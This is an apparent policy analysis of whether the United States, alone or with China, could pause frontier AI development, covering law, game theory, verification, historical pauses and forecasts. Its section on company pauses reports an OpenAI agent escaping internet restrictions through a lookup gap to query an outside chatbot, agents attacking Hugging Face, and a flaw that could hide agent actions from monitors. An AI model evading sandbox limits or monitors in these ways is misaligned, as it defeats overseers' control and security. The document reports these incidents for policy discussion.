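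Trump has relied on promises from AI companies for frontier safety. The White House Accord of 29 September, which he signed with the heads of the main AI companies and Nvidia, centres on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

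Neither deadline obliges anyone to slow down, but the Accord could make a law more or less likely. Republicans can argue that Congress should wait to see whether the auditors do their job. But if a company misses a deadline, or an auditor finds that a company cannot control its models, supporters of compulsory rules will have a specific failure to cite. The Accord also leaves room for later regulation, and Congress could turn the Accord's promises into legal duties instead of writing new rules from scratch.

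### Could a president order a pause alone?

A president who wanted a pause would probably need authority from Congress. American lawyers usually begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against its will. If no statute supported an order to stop training, any company that refused to obey would immediately challenge it in court.

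Sanders has urged the country to treat AI as a national emergency. Only a president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act, and the declaration only activates powers that Congress has written into other laws. The best known of those laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers threats that come largely from abroad and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could support action against a foreign developer or investor, but it is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains a model in the United States.

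The Defense Production Act is another possibility, though Congress has to renew it periodically. It lets a president put orders needed for national defence ahead of others and direct scarce materials. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report very large training runs, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Requiring reports is a much smaller step than forbidding training. A president might try to direct chips away from frontier training, but the companies would argue that Congress passed the law to increase production for defence, not to stop an industry.

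The same act might help more with pacing. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. A president could try to use it for the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants. But companies could refuse to join, and a court might doubt that a slowdown serves national defence.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its emergency orders would spare a later president from having to stretch a statute written for something else.

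### Campaign money and lobbying

Casar accuses Republican leaders of courting AI billionaires for contributions from their super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Elon Musk gave the largest individual sum, a record $486 million to super PACs, according to a headline carried by Political Wire's *Democrat Flips Minnesota House Seat in Major Upset* (2026). That money is a poor measure of spending against a pause, because Musk has many political interests and endorsed Amodei's call for pacing.

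Companies are adjusting to the new Congress. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers before Huang testified in early December, though its immediate problem was chip exports.

Campaigners for a pause have much less to spend. In the first week of December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Its seven-figure budget is at most about a fiftieth of Musk's donations. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects the politicians who now oppose any restriction to give way suddenly once they find their position untenable.

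### Employees and outside experts

Some of the most effective witnesses for a pause are current or former employees of the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon.

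These warnings are hard to dismiss as ignorance, and WLRN names Coxon's resignation among the events that put pressure on Congress. But the researchers disagree about the remedy. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that no one company or country could solve the problem alone, which supports international coordination more than an American pause. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, but that some thought the problem could be fixed while others wanted training to stop.

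A statement organised that month by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Its signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. But the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement is therefore poor evidence that they agree on a pause, though it may make lawmakers less willing to rely on Anthropic's promises.

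### Why opposition to data centres is different

Opposition to data centres is broader than support for a frontier pause, and it is growing. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% favoured them. Annenberg's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which reports a second round of results, shows majorities opposed in every age group. Among people aged 65 and over, opposition had risen from 41% to 57%.

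Most opponents have local reasons. In polling described by RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% named water use as a major concern and another 18% named energy, while 14% gave a negative view of AI itself as their main concern. This helps to explain the unusual alliance against data centres, which includes both Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost the Michigan Senate race to El-Sayed, supported a one-year moratorium.

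Politicians can address local complaints without restricting frontier training. A company can build its own power supply, as six large AI and data-centre companies promised to do in March, or pay more to the community. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was allowing one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

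Concern about electricity can bring the parties together in the Senate. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from costs linked to data centres. That was more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto, but the vote was only procedural, and the bill would also make some construction easier. Those 73 senators are not necessarily potential allies for campaigners who want a frontier pause, because a senator who votes to keep power bills down may be happy for companies to train better models.

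### What would have to change

The simplest route to a federal pause before Trump leaves office in January 2029 is for Trump to change his mind. Democrats can put some pressure on him, because he needs Congress to pass 12 spending bills each year and Democratic votes in the Senate to confirm cabinet members. They could attach a pause to a spending bill and dare him to veto it. But they would risk a government shutdown over AI when they also want concessions on living costs, and many of them would accept audits instead of a pause.

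A serious accident could produce the Republican votes to override him. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, published by PauseAI, which campaigns for one, argues that incidents or mass unemployment could suddenly win over people who would not otherwise consider a pause, so supporters should have their proposals ready. But although the Hugging Face attack led to bills and hearings, Congress had still passed no frontier safety law by early December. An accident that killed people would be harder to ignore, though members might still respond with an emergency order against one company.

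States can act without Trump's signature. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and PauseAI argues that a ban in California alone could halt the most advanced development. Companies would try to move the work elsewhere, and Congress or the courts might block the law. Trahan's bill would not impose a pause, but it matters to supporters of one because it would let states keep stricter rules.

Otherwise, supporters will probably have to wait for a new president. They would need a candidate willing to campaign for a pause, and the votes of four Republican senators if the Senate's seats and rules stayed the same. Two-thirds of voters now prefer safety standards, and supporters would also have to persuade them that standards are not enough.

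## Could the United States and China pause together?

The two governments could pause together if both came to fear losing control of AI more than falling behind. Neither has said it does. By early December 2026 they had agreed in writing to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of incidents, but had not agreed to slow AI development.

A pause of several years would need China to take part, because an American pause alone would not hold back the rest of the world for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. Trump puts the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

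### When each side would rather race

Suppose each government must choose between pausing and racing. If one races alone, it gains a lead worth 4 points and its rival loses 4. If either races, both also suffer expected damage, because an AI that escapes control in one country threatens the other too. The table uses made-up numbers to show each country's total when that damage is small (1 point) and when it is large (6 points).

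| Choices | Small danger: US, China | Large danger: US, China |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the US races | 3, −5 | −2, −10 |
| Only China races | −5, 3 | −10, −2 |
| Both race | −1, −1 | −6, −6 |

When the danger is small, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if China pauses, and −1 instead of −5 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused.

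When the danger is large, a country that races alone gets a payoff of −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get from a joint pause. Each government therefore wants to pause if the other does. But if the other races, racing (−6) is still better than pausing (−10). This is a coordination problem, so the result depends on what each government expects the other to do.

How confident a government must be that its rival will pause depends on the value of a lead, *G*, and the damage, *D*. Compared with racing, pausing gains *D* − *G* if the rival pauses and loses *G* if the rival races. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is the better bet when *p*(*D* − *G*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which simplifies to *p* > *G*/*D*. In the large-danger case, a government must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause. If the damage were 40 points instead of 6, any chance above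 10% would be enough. If the damage is smaller than the value of a lead, even certainty that the rival will pause is not enough, and the governments are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections can help even then. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a secret project early enough for the other country to resume work and prevent the cheating country from gaining a lead. The average payoff from cheating is (1 − *q*)*G* − *D*. In the small-danger case, this payoff is negative when *q* exceeds 75%, so two governments that saw only a modest danger could still keep an agreement if each expected to be caught cheating.

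The model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it did, a government that was frightened enough might pause alone. The model also assumes that both governments have the same fears, but one unconcerned government is enough to keep both racing.

### How dangerous the two governments think AI is

Most of Trump's remarks fit the small-danger column. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Back in Washington, he said "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). If a lead is worth that much to him, only a very large danger would make him want a pause.

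China's position is less clear. Two days after Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Because Beijing was rejecting both a slowdown and restrictions on China, its response is poor evidence of how it would treat an offer of equal limits.

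Chinese officials do warn about losing control of AI. A day after the fear-mongering remark, Guo said countries should strengthen AI safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its list of risks and recommends countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These officials want AI managed more carefully, which is very different from wanting a cap on it.

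### What they have agreed in writing

In September the two countries held the first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House published a fact sheet with commitments to a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures. The governments then set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

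Neither commitment limits what a company may build. The incident channel could stop either government from mistaking a rogue AI agent for a deliberate attack, and it would give officials practice in sharing sensitive information. On the day the governments announced it, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### What they have only said

The promises from Shenzhen are looser. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account, in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should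 guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention guardrails.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions by itself (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from their talks. Even if the two countries signed one, it would restrict how armies use AI but leave companies free to train better models.

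A US rule that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### The United Nations

The United Nations is unlikely to impose a pause unless both countries have already accepted it, because each can veto a Security Council resolution. At a Council session on 23 September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and said governments should share best practices instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and more cross-border cooperation, and France wanted an international framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

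The United States and China disagree about where to negotiate as well as what to negotiate. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, while Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested the Security Council start with narrow agreements that every state could support. His example was a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the first level of agreement in his essay.

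### A draft of a full agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a much stronger deal. The institute is a Californian nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would form the first executive council and bring in as many other countries as they could.

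The main rule limits how much computation a company may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The draft would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These limits are low. The FRONTIER Act's audit rules start at 10²⁶, a hundred times the draft's ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would prohibit training it again. Companies could keep running the models they had when the agreement began.

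To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take roughly two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so one small hidden cluster would pose little threat.

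The draft would also ban some research, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after about four years, a training run at the legal ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that required 10²⁶ operations at the start. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is practical here because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

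Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them started working towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then go further to disrupt the project. The draft estimates that without these powers, the next-closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI, which might take decades.

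The paper acknowledges that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. It proposes building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency. If the result were a formal treaty, American ratification would require the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder design that borrows from nuclear energy regulation. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. That would be a strong incentive for countries that depend on imported chips, but a weaker one for China, which is developing its own.

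### How each side could check the other

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. They assumed that leaders on both sides firmly supported it, but that a well-funded state might still try to cheat. The table gives their judgement of the main methods.

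| Method | How it works | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras | Possible immediately, if governments let inspectors in |
| Location checks | A chip shows roughly where it is by how quickly it answers distant servers | Needs chips with better protection against tampering |
| Repeating work | Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs the owner has declared | Difficult, because both sides must trust the data centre that repeats the work |
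| Slow connections | Groups of chips can exchange only small amounts of data with other groups | Probably possible with minor changes to existing technology |
| Guard processors | A secure processor beside each chip records or restricts its work | One version could be ready to add to existing chips within about two years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Employees tell inspectors what they are working on | Likely to be effective |

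Slow connections are a promising way to tell training from inference. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers a customer's question sends out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with a slow connection to the outside could serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement very soon if they had to, even though most of the methods need years of research first. Access makes up for the missing technology, because a government that lets inspectors walk around its data centres doesn't need perfect guard processors. Their optimism therefore depends heavily on the political will they assume, which neither the United States nor China has shown.

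### Does a pause get harder to arrange with time?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Chips may spread to too many places to track, and developers may learn to train large models across many small sites. On the figures above, a hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips, costing about $50 million in total, could in principle reach the draft's ceiling in a week if they worked together perfectly.

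Creating a dangerous model would be the hardest change to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte, roughly the storage of a laptop, and a government has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, an agreement would have to police inference as well as training.

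The evidence is strongest on training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the higher figure, the hundredfold gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ would close in just over a year. The case on hardware is weaker for now, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and very few factories make the best chips.

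Verification may also get easier with time, since guard processors could be ready in a few years and an accident could persuade leaders to accept inspections. Barnett rates a government's refusal to allow verification as reversible, but progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. He admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, which makes it hard to test his claim that the chance to pause is disappearing. That uncertainty is still a reason to take precautions such as tracking chips and sharing information about data centres, which require little and keep the option of a pause open.

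He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. Amodei says that AI has drastically sped up AI research since the summer, so some companies' internal models may already meet this definition. If they do, halting training would no longer be enough, and a pause would also have to restrict inference. That would cost investors much more, because it would affect the income that AI companies earn today.

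### Trust and military advantage

Sceptics doubt that either government would let its rival inspect closely enough to verify a pause. Some AI chips may be in secret military sites, and if a country closed those sites to inspectors, the other could not be sure it had paused. Trump said in September that a country in the lead does not "open it up". Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks that Beijing's aim in this year's summits was to keep talking and stall. A government that believed this would expect China to use a pause to catch up in secret.

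Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still allowed invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms-reduction treaties. The comparison is useful, but it makes a joint AI pause look easier than it would be. Each side already had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few would not have changed the balance of power, but one hidden training run might.

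The record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is mixed as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues think that a single secret superintelligence could be as deadly as a nuclear war, so the agreement they propose would have to do better than that treaty.

AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. American chip controls might eventually weaken that advantage. They slow Chinese developers today but also give China a reason to build a separate supply chain that would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

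The military objection to a pause is that better AI may help a country win a war. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Supporters of a pause answer that an AI nobody can control is no use to the army that owns it. This argument will persuade leaders who already think the danger is large, but a leader who thinks engineers can control the system will still want to have it first.

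The United States might not need China's agreement for a short pause. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong chip controls and protection against theft preserved the American lead, Washington could restrain frontier development for a time through its own laws. This is close to Amodei's plan. It also fits the view of Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, that Trump's policy is to manage the risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage. Talks about incidents are compatible with both aims, but a joint cap on training would conflict with keeping the advantage, because the United States would have to stop extending its lead and let Chinese inspectors confirm this.

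## What do past pauses and current forecasts say about the odds?

The chance of a federal pause on frontier AI before 2029 is roughly 5–12%. Governments have stopped profitable industries before, but in the two clearest cases they acted within weeks of a disaster. In August 2026 a team of forecasters put the chance of a pause by the US Senate at about 5%, and events since then justify only a modest increase.

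### Four pauses on other technologies

| Pause | Who imposed it | What came before | Length | Private money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists, voluntarily | Fear of planned experiments, but no accident | 7 months | Almost none |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | US government | An explosion that killed 11 people | 4½ months | 33 rigs and the wells they were due to drill |
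| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US government | Safety lapses in laboratories, but no deaths | 38 months | Very little |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | German government | The Fukushima accident in Japan | 3 months, then permanent for eight reactors | Reactors supplying over a fifth of the country's electricity |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists complied, as far as anyone knows. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules requiring stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

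The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research had little income to lose. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) credits the Asilomar conference with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but warns that scientific rivals sometimes hold back and commercial ones rarely do.

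Gain-of-function research makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. American officials stopped paying for some of it in October 2014, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu. The decision halted 21 projects on influenza, SARS and MERS, though the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them resume. Officials ended the pause in December 2017, when they had a new procedure for reviewing such work. President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025, so he does not oppose research pauses on principle. But the government could stop these scientists by withholding its own grants, and it can't stop OpenAI or Anthropic that way because they are privately funded.

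The drilling moratorium is a closer match. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, and within six weeks the Obama administration had ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling there. In June a federal judge blocked the order because officials had not justified stopping every rig after one had failed. The administration issued a revised version in July and lifted it in October, once new safety rules were in place. Companies still had to wait for permits, and regulators did not approve the first well of the kind they had halted until the end of February 2011, so the moratorium stopped new wells for about nine months, although it officially lasted four and a half.

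That September, the government estimated that the moratorium would cut drilling companies' spending by about $1.8 billion and temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 Gulf Coast jobs. Those job losses are hard to find in later data. Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist, compared employment across the region in *The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deep Water Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014). He found that employment and wages rose in the Louisiana parishes that depended most on oil. Clean-up work supplied many of the new jobs, so the moratorium may still have done harm. Some equipment also left the Gulf, including two rigs that Diamond Offshore sent to Egypt and Congo.

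Share prices are weaker evidence of the moratorium's effect, because the spill hurt many of the same companies at the same time. BP lost about half its market value between the explosion and the end of June, but investors were mainly worried about the bill for the damage.

Germany moved faster. Three days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant on 11 March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended her recent decision to let German reactors run longer. The next day she announced that the seven oldest would shut for three months. Her party faced a state election on 27 March, which it lost to a coalition led by the Greens. None of the seven reactors restarted, nor did an eighth that was already out of service. That summer, parliament voted to close the rest by 2022.

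*The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Stocks Worldwide* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) compared energy shares' actual and expected returns in the week after the Fukushima accident. Nuclear utilities' shares had abnormal returns in Japan, Germany and France, but not in the United States, where the government kept its reactors open. This suggests investors were pricing in what each government might do, although France kept its reactors too.

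E.ON, one of the four utilities that owned the reactors, said in August 2011 that it might cut as many as 11,000 jobs and partly blamed the phase-out. The utilities sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion, so shareholders recovered some of their losses ten years later.

In the two cases with a lot of private money at stake, the pause followed a disaster. Both governments could also act under existing law, because drilling and nuclear power were already licensed industries. An American president has no comparable statute for stopping frontier training, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide only part of that authority.

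These four cases show how pauses come about, but not how often, because they leave out every technology that people wanted to pause and nobody did. Even a disaster doesn't guarantee a pause. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, American regulators let the model keep flying. They grounded it the following March, after a second crash had killed 157 more people and after China and many other countries had already grounded it. Trump, then in his first term, announced the American grounding himself. It lasted 20 months and applied to one type of aircraft.

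### When AI companies stopped themselves

OpenAI halted frontier training twice within three months in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first halt, which the company disclosed in August. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

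The halt was expensive for OpenAI, which said that the security work had caused significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. Its competitors did not have to follow, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's decision to press ahead.

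The second halt followed an incident on 20 September. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI had given an agent a search task without access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, it sent 18 more. OpenAI abandoned the agent's model and stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

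In August the company had said its staff should pause a suspicious run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This run continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, partly because people were unsure whether to stop it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* put at 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments in which its models now train. On 22 October, two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds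 of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A large developer can evidently stop and restart within two weeks, which weakens the claim that a short pause is technically impractical. OpenAI's 11-day pause is much weaker evidence about a year-long one, because it was too short for a rival to overtake the company or for customers to leave, and because OpenAI chose when to restart.

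Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

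Nine months later it announced the six-week delay to its next flagship model anyway. Companies seem more willing to slow down at a time they choose than to promise to do so in advance. Kaplan's reason also supports a law, since a rule that bound every developer would remove his worry about rivals.

### Forecasts of a government pause

The most useful forecast comes from Sentinel, a team of forecasters that regularly publishes estimates of global risks. In August 2026, its forecasters estimated the chance that the US Senate would succeed in pausing American AI development before 2029 at 5.2% without a treaty with China and 19% with one. The treaty presumably did not have to be an agreement to pause, or the second figure would have been far higher. The overall chance of a pause is about 8% if the chance of a treaty is 20%, and about 6% if the chance of a treaty is 5%.

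Play-money traders on Manifold were about as sceptical of an international pause. In early 2025 they put the chance of one on large training runs being in effect on 1 January 2028 at 5%. An earlier Manifold question, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, covered limits on large training runs by January 2025 and resolved "no".

Narrower rules have higher forecast odds than a pause. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) listed a related question that showed a 35% chance of a federal requirement for safety checks on AI models. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed the price of a broader question on Kalshi, a real-money exchange.

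| Question | Forecaster and date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Senate pauses American AI development before 2029, without a treaty with China | Sentinel, August 2026 | 5.2% (range 2–10%) |
| The same, with a treaty | Sentinel, August 2026 | 19% (range 12–30%) |
| International pause on large training runs in effect on 1 January 2028 | Manifold, early 2025 | 5% |
| Federal law, regulation or order requires safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus, September 2025 | 35% |
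| Congress passes a law restricting how companies make, train, use or trade language models by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi price on Solflare, spring 2026 | 32% |
| Binding federal law or executive order explicitly addresses AI risks by the end of 2026 | Sentinel, July 2026 | 60% (range 53–70%) |

Every row predates Amodei's September essay and the November midterms. The Democrats' victory should raise the odds of a pause, but by less than the size of the victory suggests. Suppose the forecasters in August gave Democrats an even chance of winning the Senate and thought a pause twice as likely if they did. Their 5.2% forecast would then average about 3.5% under a Republican Senate and 7% under a Democratic one, so the result alone would raise the forecast to about 7%. The effect of September's events is harder to estimate, because the heads of the main AI companies endorsed slowing down and Trump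 rejected it.

Some other figures come from scenarios that assume a pause, so they are not estimates of how likely one is. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, for example, works through a two-year international halt that starts in 2028.

### Forecasts of a company pause

Expectations of a voluntary pause rose a great deal in 2026. On 3 June, the price on a Kalshi market implied a 10% chance that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Within about two months, OpenAI did something that fits that description. On 10 October, traders on Polymarket, another exchange, put the chance that Anthropic in particular would pause training by the end of that month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts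 a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its six-week delay a month after that deadline.

The two prices come from different questions, so they don't show the odds of a single event rising from 10% to 40%. But traders thought the second event was much more likely, even though the question named one company instead of four and allowed three weeks instead of seven months.

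### Why the prices need care

Few people trade on these questions, so one confident trader can move a price by several points. The Kalshi market had taken in $27,258 by February 2026, more than a year after it opened, according to a copy of its page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. In the 24 hours before ClearMarket's reading, $4 changed hands. A similar question, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, stood at 25% with three traders. The narrower Manifold question of whether a leading developer would announce a pause in all its training runs above a certain size before 2026 stood at 4% with 59 traders.

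Loosely worded questions cause as much trouble. The contract terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* count a pause in work on "any model" or in "any other AI research", which would include one cancelled experiment. One trader complained in January that companies routinely delay models over safety concerns. Polymarket's question on data centres, described in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, had 260 traders in June 2026 and would pay out for a qualifying moratorium anywhere in the United States. Anyone who read its price as the chance of a national moratorium would badly misjudge the odds. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets cover few questions and that people constantly game the rules for settling them.

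Heavy trading makes prediction market prices more accurate, but they can still be wrong. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* lists three elections in 2026 in which the favourite lost, including a candidate for governor of Wisconsin whom traders had given a 95% chance of winning. On the Friday before the midterms, traders on the same exchanges gave Democrats at least a 70% chance of winning the Senate, and Democrats won it.

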